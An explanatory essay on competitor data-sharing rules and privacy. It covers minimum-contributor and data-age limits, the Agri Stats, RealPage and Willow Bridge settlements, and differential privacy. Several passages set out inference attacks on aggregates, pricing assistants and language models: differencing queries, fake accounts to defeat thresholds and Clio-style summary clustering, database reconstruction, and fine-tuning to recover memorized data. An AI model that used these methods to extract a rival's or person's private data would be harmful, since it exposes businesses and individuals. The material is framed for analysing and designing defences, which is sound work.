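Telling a contributor its rank can help it narrow down its rivals' figures. Suppose three hotels of equal size, including B, charge an average of $190, and B charges $180. B can work out that the other two rates add up to $390, but they could be, for example, $100 and $290. If the report also ranks B as the cheapest, B knows that both rates are at least $180, so neither can be above $210.

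Knowing the number of participants also helps B work out its rivals' prices. If the average is $190 and B charges $180, the rest average $200 if there is one other hotel, $195 if there are two and $192 if there are five. Without the number, B doesn't know which of these figures is right, or whether it is one rival's price or an average of several.

According to the US Department of Justice, the government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices on products the reports listed as underpriced as to lower them on products listed as overpriced. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. After accounting for other influences, Rysman estimated that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon,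 and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped.

Agri Stats denies wrongdoing, and the government settled before these estimates could be tested at trial. The pork and turkey figures depend heavily on Rysman's adjustments, because the pandemic disrupted meat markets a few months after the reports stopped. The bacon result is somewhat more persuasive, because prices moved one way when reporting began and the other way when it ended. In private litigation, Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reports that a federal judge let some claims against Tyson and another company go to trial but granted summary judgment to other defendants.

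The Justice Department filed the proposed settlement on 7 May 2026, subject to a court's approval. Agri Stats agreed to follow its terms in the meantime. It may no longer sell the sales reports, name or count the participants, or tell a processor how it ranks. Most production, cost and labour figures may appear only as averages for the industry or for a quarter of it, and the data must be at least 45 days old on average. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that a separate settlement with consumers also removes competitor-specific prices and some rankings.

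For the remaining reports, the government accepted looser contributor limits than those of 1996. A statistic that reflects at least half of the sales in a segment needs data from at least three processors, none with more than a 70% share. EMI, a subsidiary that sells more aggregated price reports to anyone, faces a stricter test for new product categories, which need at least five processors, none with more than a 50% share. The formula above gives the least protection each pair of limits could provide if B knew everyone's share and its estimates for everyone except A were off by 10%.

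| Rule | Minimum contributors | Largest share | B's error about A, with the shares most favourable to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 safety zone | 5 | 25% | 20% |
| EMI's new categories | 5 | 50% | close to 0 |
| Agri Stats' remaining reports | 3 | 70% | close to 0 |

The last two rules allow A and B to supply nearly all the data between them. Protection therefore depends largely on the ban on naming and counting participants. The ban makes it harder for either company to subtract its own data and infer the other's, but in a small industry an insider can guess much of what the ban hides. The complaint names only eight pork processors in the exchange.

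A single company could also, in principle, meet the minimum for quartile averages by itself. Each quartile needs data from at least three complexes, which are production sites, and a large processor can own several. The US Department of Justice describes no minimum number of owners per quartile.

The sales reports also show a harm that no contributor limit would prevent. A processor that learned its price was below average could raise it with little fear of losing the customer, even without knowing what any particular rival charged. Averaging the prices of fifty processors would not have prevented this. The government ended the sales reports instead of trying to fix them with a higher minimum.

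### Subtracting one release from another

Two averages can together reveal one contributor's figure even if each satisfies the rules. Suppose the vendor publishes an average of $190 for five hotels, then adds A's data for the same month and publishes a corrected average of $192 for six. The first five rates add up to $950 and all six add up to $1,152, so A charges $202. This method, called differencing, works for outsiders as well as contributors because it doesn't require knowing any individual rate.

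The estimate is less exact if the releases cover different months. If the other five hotels' rates rose by 1% in total, B's estimate of A's rate would be $9.50 too high, an error of nearly 5%. Rounding both averages to the nearest dollar also helps, because B can then only place A's rate within $5.50 on either side of $202. This gives A some protection, but not much if B wants to know whether A is discounting by $30.

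A list of participants makes differencing easier because it shows whose arrival or departure changed the average. According to the Agri Stats complaint, the pork processor Seaboard left the reports for a time in 2017, and an executive at its competitor Smithfield wrote to ask when it would return. The complaint doesn't allege that Smithfield then subtracted one report from another, but Smithfield could have used the participant lists to work out which reports to compare.

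Software that answers questions on request makes the problem much worse. B might ask for the average rate of all twelve downtown hotels, and then for the average of those with fewer than 300 rooms. If A is the only hotel with 300 or more, the second answer covers the other eleven. B can then multiply each average by its number of hotels and subtract the second total from the first to get A's rate. Both answers would pass a minimum-contributor rule. Agri Stats let pork processors query the previous week's data through an online system called Dataminer, and an AI assistant with access to pooled bookings would accept a far wider range of questions.

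The vendor can restrict users to a few fixed categories, or compare every new answer with all earlier ones before releasing it. Fixed categories are safer but make the assistant much less useful. Checking against earlier answers gets harder as the number of users grows, because two customers can each ask a harmless question and combine the answers.

### Colluding and invented contributors

A minimum number of contributors protects A only to the extent that the others keep their figures from each other. In the example of five equal hotels, B's estimate of A's rate is off by at most 30% when B has to guess the other three hotels' rates. If C shares its rate with B, the maximum error falls to 20%, and if D also shares, it falls to 10%. If all four of the other hotels pool their figures, they learn A's rate exactly.

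B can also invent other contributors by registering three fictitious hotels and submitting made-up bookings for them. The vendor then has five contributors with 20% each. This meets even the 1996 thresholds, but B knows four of the five figures.

How easily B can do this depends on how the vendor admits contributors. Agri Stats sent a specialist to each new subscriber for a setup that took two to three weeks, then drew data from the subscriber's accounting records. Faking a chicken processor under those conditions would be very expensive. But many online services require little more than an email address and a payment card, so the number of accounts there is a poor guide to the number of independent firms. The vendor has to verify who owns each account, and should probably count only contributors with some history of real business.

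Contributors can also work together to distort a shared figure without extracting anything from it. Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States* reports that Cal-Maine, Versova and Hickman's Egg Ranch settled claims that they colluded to manipulate benchmark prices. A contributor count would not detect that either, because it measures only how many firms take part, not whether they act independently.

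Recommendations can leak private information in the same ways. In *"You Might Also Like"* (2011), Joseph Calandrino and colleagues studied collaborative filtering, which recommends items by comparing many users' histories. Online shops often publish lists of products that the same customers bought. An attacker who knows a few of the target's purchases can watch the lists attached to those products. If a new product appears or rises on several of the lists at about the same time, the target has probably just bought it, because few other customers share that combination of purchases. The attack requires no account and no false data. The researchers examined it with data from Hunch, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Amazon.

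An attacker can use fake accounts to learn a user's private history from a system that bases recommendations on the *k* users most similar to the one asking. The attacker creates *k* accounts and gives each one the part of the target's history that the attacker already knows. The *k* users most similar to any one fake account are then likely to be the other *k* − 1 fakes and the target. If they are, any recommended item that is not in the copied history must have come from the target.

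A pricing assistant that bases its advice on the ten most similar hotels could have the same weakness. B could invent ten hotels with the same size, location and public prices as A. Advice to any one of them would then draw on the other nine and A, whose bookings B wants to know, and would still meet a ten-contributor minimum.

### Many accurate answers

Even a large minimum number of contributors fails to protect individuals' data if a system answers enough questions accurately. *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, 2003) proved this for a database with one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, for each of *n* people. An attacker may choose any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. If the system adds errors much smaller than √*n* to its answers, the attacker can ask roughly *n*(log *n*)² questions about random groups and then reconstruct almost the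 whole database with a practical amount of computing.

The attacker searches for a set of bits that fits all the answers. Suppose there are 10,000 people and a candidate set is wrong about 1,000 of them. For a random group, the candidate's count will typically differ from the true count by about 16 or more. If the system's errors are always below, say, three, a few questions are enough to rule that candidate out. After many questions, the only candidates left are wrong about very few people. Linear programming, a standard method for solving many constraints at once, can find a good candidate without testing them one by one.

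Each random group contains about 5,000 people, and each person accounts for a tiny share of the count. Every question would therefore pass a minimum of five contributors, or of a thousand, and any reasonable limit on one person's share. The rules test each answer separately, so they don't stop an attack that depends on what the answers reveal together.

A monthly report with forty fixed averages is much less vulnerable, because readers cannot choose the groups and get few equations for many unknowns. An assistant that computes averages for any group a user describes is much closer to the system Dinur and Nissim studied. Its vendor can limit the number and variety of answers or deliberately add larger errors. Differential privacy provides a precise way to add those errors.

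### Thresholds for written summaries

AI companies also use minimum counts when they summarise what people do with their models. Anthropic described its tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, then checks the rest for private information.

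Requiring a minimum number of contributors protects a written summary less than it protects an average. In an average of 100 equally weighted contributors, a change in one contributor's figure moves the result by only a hundredth as much. A written summary has no such weights, so the dominance limit can't be applied to it. A model that reads 100 descriptions may mention a striking detail that appears in only one of them. Protection therefore depends mostly on whether the models remove that detail at one of the other stages.

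Fake accounts are a problem here too. An attacker who knows roughly what someone discussed could send many similar conversations from different accounts, hoping the software clusters them with the target's. The attacker's own conversations would then satisfy the minimum, and any specific detail in the summary that the attacker didn't write would probably have come from the target. The attack would still have to get past the instructions and checks, but nobody can say in advance how often those will fail.

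### Why a count does not stop memorization

A vendor cannot rely on training only on data from many hotels to protect A, because a model can memorize a secret from a single sentence. In the fine-tuning example with 200 hotels and 500 documents each, A supplies 0.5% of the data, far below any dominance limit. But if the other 199 hotels have never mentioned A's client, their documents do nothing to hide A's rate for that client.

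A model with billions of weights can store many facts separately, unlike an average, which combines all the figures into one number. The relevant count is therefore the number of contributors behind each fact, which is one for A's corporate rate.

The vendor could apply the rule to each phrase instead of the whole dataset, and train only on phrases that at least five owners supplied. This would keep standard booking language and exclude A's rate for a named client. It is a much better use of the rule, but it discards most of the specific detail that made customers' documents worth training on. The filter would also have to recognise the same fact in different words, because matching exact phrases can miss one owner's secret when it is spread across several harmless-looking phrases.

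### Whether to restore the safe harbour

American businesses and their lawyers mostly want the 1996 zone back, or something like it. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, recommends in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* restoring the zone as a baseline and adding tiers for data that is aggregated, anonymised or old. It considers most information sharing beneficial and argues that the savings from clear rules would outweigh the harm from occasional bad exchanges. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel said that many lawyers across many industries had relied on the zone for nearly three decades. Another wanted safe harbours but thought the agencies could set standards without specifying a number of competitors or an age for the data.

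The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours stronger enforcement, urges the agencies to do without safe harbours and safety zones. When the Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines, it also objected that these zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. On this view, a firm whose data exchange raises prices should not gain immunity just because the exchange passes a numerical test.

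The two sides disagree mainly about whether aggregated figures can do much harm. ITIF would presume exchanges lawful if the information is not strategic and is old and aggregated enough. The US Department of Justice, in explaining the Agri Stats settlement, warned that even averages and anonymised data may reduce competition, and that the risk depends on the market. The Agri Stats evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Processors did use averages to find prices they could raise, but they received them weekly, for narrow product categories, along with ranks and sales advice. Those reports fell far outside the 1996 zone, so the estimated price effects are weak evidence about the effects of surveys inside it.

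The case for restoring the safe harbour is strongest for the occasional surveys it was written for, which have fixed questions and verified participants. In such a survey, requiring at least five contributors and capping each one's share at 25% gives meaningful protection against subtraction, and certainly more than the limits in the Agri Stats settlement. If the agencies applied the same numbers to a pricing assistant, each answer could qualify for the safe harbour while a customer with enough questions or accounts worked out a rival's rate by combining the answers. A safe harbour for such a system would also have to limit which answers one customer, or several acting together, can combine.

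## Rules on how old shared data must be

The 1996 safety zone required survey data to be more than three months old. Firms keep changing their prices, so hotel B should learn little from hotel A's prices last year about what A will charge next month, and B can't undercut a discount that has already ended.

An age limit also makes it harder for competitors to police an agreement to keep prices high. Suppose A and B have such an agreement and A secretly breaks it with a discount that earns it an extra $10,000 a month. A gains $15,000 if B finds out and retaliates after six weeks, but $120,000 if B takes a year to find out, so the delay makes cheating much more tempting. The US Department of Justice lists this kind of monitoring among the dangers of shared information. It also warns that firms may not cut prices if they expect rivals to see the cut and match it. Both dangers shrink as the data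 gets older, but the department describes the risk as a spectrum and doesn't give an age at which it ends.

### How quickly a price goes out of date

Suppose A's corporate rate drifts around a usual level of $160, and let *r* be the correlation between one month's rate and the next. If *r* is 1, this month's rate predicts next month's perfectly, and if it is 0, this month's rate is no help. In the simplest model, each month's deviation from $160 is *r* times the previous month's deviation plus a random change. After *t* months, the original deviation has shrunk by a factor of *r*ᵗ, which is also the correlation between today's rate and the rate *t* months ago. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other explains, so old data explains

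*r*^(2*t*)

of the variation in today's rate. If the rate typically strays $20 from its usual level, B's typical error after seeing the old rate is $20 × √(1 − *r*^(2*t*)).

| Age of the data | Explained if *r* = 0.95 | B's error | Explained if *r* = 0.99 | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 86% | $8 | 97% | $3 |
| 3 months | 74% | $10 | 94% | $5 |
| 12 months | 29% | $17 | 79% | $9 |
| 16 months | 19% | $18 | 72% | $10 |

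If B knew only the usual level, its error would be $20. A year-old rate barely improves on that when *r* is 0.95, but it cuts the error by more than half when *r* is 0.99. At 0.99, the data takes about five years to become as useless to B as it is after one year at 0.95. This difference of 0.04 in the monthly correlation is hard to notice from one month to the next, but it determines whether a 12-month rule works. The pricing vendor has every hotel's history and could measure *r* before choosing an age limit.

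Real price data doesn't lose its value this smoothly. Hotel rates follow the seasons, so A's plan for last November may reveal more about this November than its plan for last August does. A 12-month rule releases the November plan just as it becomes useful again. If A has fixed a client's rate by contract for two years, a 23-month-old figure is still exactly right, but it may be worthless two months later. The US Department of Justice similarly notes that when firms renew contracts only every six months or every year, information several months old may still describe the current market.

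The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors make the age at which data becomes historic depend on the industry, with no fixed threshold. For example, they suggest that information can count as historic when it is several times older than the average length of the industry's pricing cycles or contracts, if those lengths show how often firms renegotiate prices. In some earlier cases, the Commission had treated individual firms' data as historic after one year. If "several" means three, A's two-year corporate rates would stay sensitive for six years, while a nightly room price would be historic within weeks. The test adapts well to different markets, but a vendor can't be sure in advance that its data is old enough.

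### Agri Stats' 45 and 90 days

The Agri Stats settlement uses fixed numbers of days instead. The US Department of Justice illustrates the settlement's 45-day average with figures for February, which may not appear before 1 April. On that day, the newest figures are 32 days old and the oldest are 59 days old, so their average age is 45.5 days.

The settlement's age requirement rules out the old weekly reports, whose data was 6 to 13 days old. It changes the monthly reports very little, because their data was already 30 to 60 days old. For monthly figures, the settlement therefore relies mostly on its other terms, such as the ban on most figures for single plants and the requirement to sell the reports to anyone who wants them.

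Data that reflects a production decision must be at least 90 days old, counting from the decision. A processor's decision can affect its output weeks later, so counting from the output would hide the decision for longer, but competitors would also wait longer for figures that are useful for ordinary planning. Based on the table's figures, a 90-day delay preserves most of the information in a slow-moving market and mainly prevents competitors from reacting quickly.

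### RealPage: rivals' data at runtime

RealPage's software allegedly used private data, including signed leases, renewal offers and projected occupancy, to recommend rents to competing landlords. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which the company accepted in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, is the most detailed attempt so far to set a minimum age for the data a shared model uses. The minimum applies almost entirely to training.

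When the software recommends a rent for one landlord's building at runtime, it generally may not use other owners' private data, whether "current or historical". The US Department of Justice bases this rule on the principle that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' private data.

One of the settlement's two exceptions covers new buildings, which may not have enough history for the software to work with. RealPage may use another owner's data until the building has two years of its own, but only if the building's owner has no comparable data from another property. The clause requires the borrowed data to come from a different metropolitan area instead of setting a minimum age for it. RealPage also may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in one area.

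RealPage may also keep using answers from market surveys, such as phone calls to landlords, that it collected up to 30 September 2024. Age does matter here, since the newest answers were already almost 14 months old when the parties filed the settlement. The US Department of Justice allowed this because it did not want to disrupt parts of the software that it considered harmless.

The definitions leave another gap, because the runtime ban doesn't cover information about a rival that a landlord types into the software. If B's manager phones A, learns its planned rents and enters them, the software may use them to advise B. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) fears that this exception could defeat the ban in a market with a few large landlords. It adds that such conversations may break antitrust law on their own, but doubts that the government can police them in every local market. The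 institute also writes that RealPage may train its models on these entries. This seems to be mistaken, because the judgment bars training on them, however old they are.

### RealPage: training on year-old leases

Under the settlement, RealPage may train its models on other owners' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease, meaning one still in force. If a copy of a database is at least 16 months old when a model goes into use, none of the leases in it count as active, so RealPage does not have to check each one.

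Suppose a new model goes live on 1 January 2027. RealPage may not use a 15-month lease that began in November 2025, because although it is more than a year old, it runs until February 2027. RealPage may use a two-year lease that is also still running if it is in a database copy from August 2025, because that copy is old enough for the shortcut. The US Department of Justice accepts the shortcut because 12 months is the most common length for American leases and only about 7% are longer.

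The ban on data from active leases solves the problem of fixed contracts. A tenant who signed eleven months ago still pays the agreed rent, so the old figure is that apartment's current price. But a landlord usually starts from the old rent when setting the renewal rent. If a tenant paid $1,500 last year and landlords in the city are raising rents by about 3%, a rival can guess $1,545 and probably be close. Twelve months is the length of one lease, while the European test of several contract lengths would suggest at least two or three years. The comparison is a little unfair to RealPage's terms, since the European guidelines cover data that competitors see, while RealPage is only allowed to train on it.

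A separate clause allows RealPage to train only one model on other owners' old rent data. That model predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. RealPage may not use that data to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

### RealPage: geography, retraining and disclosure

Old data is more revealing when a model can tie it to a neighbourhood. RealPage's three existing models are therefore allowed to learn differences between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on other owners' private data must not distinguish between places within the country. The US Department of Justice reasons that states tend to be larger than the largest local housing market in its complaint.

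That is only a tendency. The settlement counts the District of Columbia as a state, although it is only the centre of a metropolitan area that extends into Virginia and Maryland, so a model could learn an effect specific to the city of Washington. In a small state with a few large landlords, one of them may also account for much of a statewide pattern. The settlement sets no minimum number of contributors to the training data and no limit on any one contributor's share.

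RealPage must also retrain its models using only data that meets these limits. Without this requirement, the existing models would still reflect the recent leases they were trained on.

The ban on disclosure is the strictest part of the settlement. RealPage may not show one landlord another's private data in its pricing software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", except for the old survey data. Even an average of fifty landlords' rents from ten years ago would be prohibited. This is much stricter than the 1996 safety zone, which would have allowed competitors to see an average of five firms' prices once the prices were three months old. The settlement uses age only to decide which data may be used to train a model.

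The US Department of Justice calls the 12-month rule and the other age requirements "agreed-upon terms" that depend on the facts of the apartment industry, and it supports them with statistics on lease lengths. It cites no attempt to extract a landlord's data from a model trained on older leases, and no measurement of how much less such a model reveals. A monitor will serve for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months, and government officials may inspect the source code and ask how RealPage trains its software. Officials could use these powers to confirm which data went into a model, but not to learn what a rival could extract from it.

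The judgment itself would last seven years and could end after four. RealPage's federal obligations about data age would then expire too.

### Criticism, denial and the court

The American Antitrust Institute argues that RealPage could combine its year-old private data with current public information about local markets. The settlement allows unlimited use of public data, and sites such as Zillow publish rents and local trends every month.

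Old private data can help a rival estimate a current private rate. Suppose that a year ago hotel A's posted price was $200 and its rate for a large client was $160, or 20% less. Today A's posted price is $230. If rival hotel B has only the old private rate, its best guess may be $160. If B also knows the posted prices and assumes that the discount hasn't changed, it can multiply today's posted price by 0.8 to get $184. The posted price changes constantly, but B can look it up, and the private discount may hardly change at all. An age limit based on how quickly A's rates change would therefore be too short. The limit should depend on how quickly the discount changes.

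The institute's objection is weaker against RealPage's actual terms than against an age rule alone. The same calculation would require a particular landlord's old discount, which the runtime ban stops RealPage from looking up. The models can still learn how far actual rents tend to fall below advertised rents across a state, but that is less useful against any particular landlord.

The institute also finds the runtime ban ambiguous. The ban protects the data of properties whose owner differs from the owner of "a Subject Property", which the settlement defines as a property that gets price recommendations. If "a Subject Property" means the one building the software is pricing at the moment, every rival is protected. If it means all buildings that use the software, only landlords who don't use it are protected, and RealPage could go on using its customers' current data in each other's recommendations.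 The institute thinks other wording in the settlement supports the stricter reading, and the Justice Department clearly assumes that reading when it explains the clause. RealPage has also agreed that a court may interpret the terms in light of their purpose, so the looser reading would be hard to defend. Still, the institute is right that the wording could easily have been clearer. It notes that the government spent years trying to enforce a 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster whose terms the government had considered unambiguous.

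The institute's broadest complaint applies however old the data is, and even if no private data is shared. RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, and each could safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice.

RealPage denies any wrongdoing. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman, a former deputy director at the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the company's past use of aggregated and anonymised private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent. The argument deserves some weight. If landlords advertise apartments at $1,800 and rent them for $1,650 after discounts, software that uses only advertised rents will overestimate competitors' prices and may recommend rents that are too high. The government replies that landlords who can't see each other's discounts have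 to compete harder. Because the two sides settled, no court will decide that disagreement between them.

RealPage also describes the settlement as essentially a commitment to changes it had been making for more than a year. This may answer the institute's question of why the company would accept limits that could make its forecasts worse, since it had apparently already decided that the limits were acceptable.

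According to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026), the government told the court in the spring that the settlement fully resolves the problem. The Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on 8 May, answers eight comments and stands by the terms.

The court had apparently not entered the judgment by 6 July 2026, since settlement papers filed that day in the same case still describe its entry as a future event. In the meantime, a separate order requires RealPage to follow the terms. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is continuing to pursue its own claims and has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their case moot. In a separate lawsuit, a judge in Tennessee has given final approval to about $360 million in settlements between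 renters and landlords, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, but that approval doesn't bring the federal terms into force.

### Willow Bridge: two rules for the same landlord

The papers of 6 July concern Willow Bridge, a Dallas company that manages more than 240,000 apartments for various owners and has its own pricing software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars the company from training that software on any outside landlord's private data and from pooling rents, discounts or occupancy figures from buildings it manages for different owners. Neither ban has an exception for old data. Willow Bridge may not even use old private data from RealPage's products that is still in its files, unless the data belongs to the owner of the building it is pricing.

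The US Department of Justice explains that competing owners should not gain access to each other's data by hiring the same manager. An earlier settlement with the landlord Cortland took the same approach. According to the department's January 2025 filings, Cortland had to stop using RealPage's software and may not train its own on any third party's private data.

But Willow Bridge may also use any product that complies with the RealPage judgment, despite the stricter rules. It could therefore replace its own software with RealPage's and get recommendations from models trained on its competitors' year-old leases. Another vendor can also qualify by certifying that its product meets either set of rules.

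The settlements allow RealPage's models to use year-old leases but forbid Willow Bridge's from doing so, and it is hard to see why the same data would be more dangerous in Willow Bridge's models. One possible reason is that RealPage accepted limits on geography and on the use of rents, and a monitor from the start, while Willow Bridge gets a monitor only in certain circumstances. Another is that a complete ban is easier to check than an age limit. But the most likely explanation is that each company negotiated over what it needed, since RealPage's models depend on data from many owners and a manager's own product may not. The settlements therefore contain at least two technical standards, and more landlords will probably rely on the looser one.

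### What age does not protect

The decay calculation assumes that the secret changes over time. Hotel A's formula for setting discounts may stay the same for five years, and its largest corporate clients may stay for ten. For secrets like these, *r* is close to 1, and waiting a year does almost nothing to protect them. A guest's diagnosis or disability may never change, and even a guest who has recovered could be embarrassed or lose a job if the past illness were revealed.

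RealPage's settlement defines competitively sensitive information to include a landlord's past and present pricing formulas, strategies and software settings, and applies the same 12-month limit to all of it. The second condition doesn't protect a formula either, because a formula has no lease that could still be active. The restriction on rent-related data would keep a year-old formula out of most models, though perhaps not out of the one that predicts renewals.

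In the Agri Stats case, the US Department of Justice notes that shared production data can help a less efficient firm copy a competitor's methods. This may lower costs, but it also reduces the reward for inventing those methods. A 90-day delay doesn't make a better way to run a plant any less worth copying.

Vendors train on old data because some of what it contains still holds. RealPage's renewal model, for example, is useful only if tenants respond to a rent increase this year much as they did last year. An age rule can remove A's plan to cut prices in November and leave the general behaviour of travellers. But A's own habits last just as long as the behaviour of travellers, and the model can learn both from the same records.

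A vendor could set a different minimum age for each kind of data, perhaps a few months for nightly prices and several contract lengths for negotiated rates, and never release formulas, client names or health details. It would have to recognise each kind reliably, but in free text, such as a manager's email explaining a discount, one sentence may contain all of them.

### Whether models forget old data

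Older data might also be safer because later changes to a model's weights can erase traces of what it learned early in training. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training image, speech and language models on particular examples, continuing training without them, and checking whether attacks on those examples became less successful. The attacks did become less successful, which suggests that data from early in a very long training run gets some protection that later data lacks.

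The protection isn't guaranteed. Jagielski and colleagues also showed that, in the worst case, a model can retain an example forever. They traced the forgetting partly to randomness in training, such as the order of the data. When they removed that randomness, the models did not forget.

Larger models also seem to forget less. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues interrupted the training of language models of different sizes with a batch of new text, then resumed training on the ordinary data. The models' ability to reproduce the new text dropped quickly at first, then levelled off, and it stayed higher in larger models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that in the finished Pythia models (2023), where a passage came in training made little difference to whether the model had memorized it.

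These results can both be true. An attack that detects faint traces can become much weaker over time, even if the few passages a model can recite word for word come fairly evenly from all stages of its training. The second finding is more worrying for hotel A, because a rate that appears in every invoice is the kind of text a model learns to recite.

A model can also start to leak personal details that it seemed to have forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that some personal details couldn't be extracted soon after the model had trained on them, but could be extracted later, after it had trained on other data. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that fine-tuning a model on a small number of similar items can recover personal information from its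 earlier training. A vendor that tests its model once and then updates it every month could therefore miss a leak that appears in a later version. If customers can fine-tune the model themselves, B might be able to recover A's details.

An age rule doesn't make a model forget data, because forgetting depends on what the model has processed since it saw the data, not on how old the data is. If a vendor retrains a model from scratch on leases that are one to three years old, the oldest lease may well be in the last batch the model processes. RealPage's settlement also covers random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. These aren't trained through a long sequence of small adjustments, so they have no early data to forget.

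A language model is usually trained on customers' documents last, during fine-tuning. Any protection from forgetting therefore goes mostly to the public web pages used at the start of training, rather than to later documents such as A's rate plan.

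## Differential privacy

A minimum age or number of contributors restricts which data a vendor may use, but does not limit what a rival can infer from the result. Differential privacy sets that limit in advance. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim showed that accurate answers to enough questions reveal almost all of a database.

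The definition compares two datasets that are identical except that hotel A's data is missing from one of them. Suppose a vendor computes a statistic or trains a model with a procedure that includes some randomness. If every possible result is almost as likely without A's data as with it, then hotel B, which sees only the result, can learn very little about A. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the formal version. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets *D* and *D*′ and any set *S* of possible results,

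Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 means that A's data can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely as it would be without that data. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

The number δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the first limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a vendor that picked one of its *n* customers at random and published that customer's whole file would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*. Developers usually set δ well below 1/*n*, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

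### What B can still learn

Suppose B wants to know whether A's data is in a model. With δ at zero, anything B observes can multiply its odds by at most *e*^ε. If B started with even odds, its belief can rise to at most 1/(1 + *e*^−ε), a formula that Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) use in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*

| ε | B's highest possible belief, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
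|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

B usually cares more about what A's data contains than about whether it was included. Changing A's rate from $160 to $170 is equivalent to removing one version of A's data and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for removal gives a guarantee of 2ε for the change. If B thinks A's rate is equally likely to be any of ten values, and ε for removal is 1, B's belief in any one value can rise to at most 45%.

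These limits apply to every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and they hold even if B already knows everyone's data except A's. B therefore can't get around them by colluding with other hotels or registering fictitious ones, though either tactic can get around a minimum-contributor rule.

B also can't weaken the guarantee by further processing a differentially private result. Even if B sent a privately trained model a million questions from a hundred accounts, the limit would stay the same. But every new result that the vendor computes from A's data uses up more of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting the epsilons add up, so twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 each give A a weaker guarantee of ε = 12 for the year.

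### Why five hotels are too few

The simplest private procedure adds random noise to an average. Suppose the vendor publishes the average rate of *n* hotels, all of which charge between $100 and $300. If one hotel changes its rate, the average moves by at most $200/*n*. To hide any such change, the vendor can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of the noise, which is also the average size of the error, has to be

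$200 / (*n*ε).

| Hotels | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Error exceeded one time in 20 | Noise scale if 12 monthly reports share ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 | $120 | $480 |
| 50 | $4 | $12 | $48 |
| 500 | $0.40 | $1.20 | $4.80 |

The noise in a single report would be barely noticeable with 500 hotels but would make the report worthless with five. To keep the average error down to $2, the vendor would need 100 hotels, 20 times the minimum in the 1996 safety zone.

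The vendor could raise ε to 8, which would reduce the noise for five hotels to $5, but the guarantee would then allow B to become nearly certain. It could also count every rate above $200 as $200. This would halve the range and the noise, but the average would be far too low in a city with expensive hotels.

Adding hotels helps more than collecting more data from each one. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun et al., 2021) proves that, for several common learning tasks, the error due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of users, but only to the square root of the number of records per user. To cut that error to a tenth, a vendor needs ten times as many hotels or a hundred times as many bookings from each. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy the most in city markets with a handful of competitors, where a leak also does the most damage.

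### Training with clipped and noisy updates

Training a model uses the data thousands of times, rather than once as an average does, so a private training method has to limit what each step reveals. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes how the software computes and applies the gradient, the adjustment to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on a batch of examples.

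In DP-SGD, the software draws each batch at random, giving every document the same small probability of inclusion. Any given invoice of A's is therefore missing from most steps, and B doesn't know which ones. The software then computes a separate gradient for each document in the batch and clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit, *C*, by shrinking it to length *C*. If *C* is 1, a routine sentence with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps all its influence, but an invoice with a surprising $163 and a gradient of length 20 keeps only a twentieth. Clipping thus tends to have the greatest effect on unusual text, which a model can learn only by memorizing.

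Next, the software sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve whose width is proportional to *C*. No document can contribute more than *C*, so the noise can partly hide any one document's presence. The software then divides the total by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

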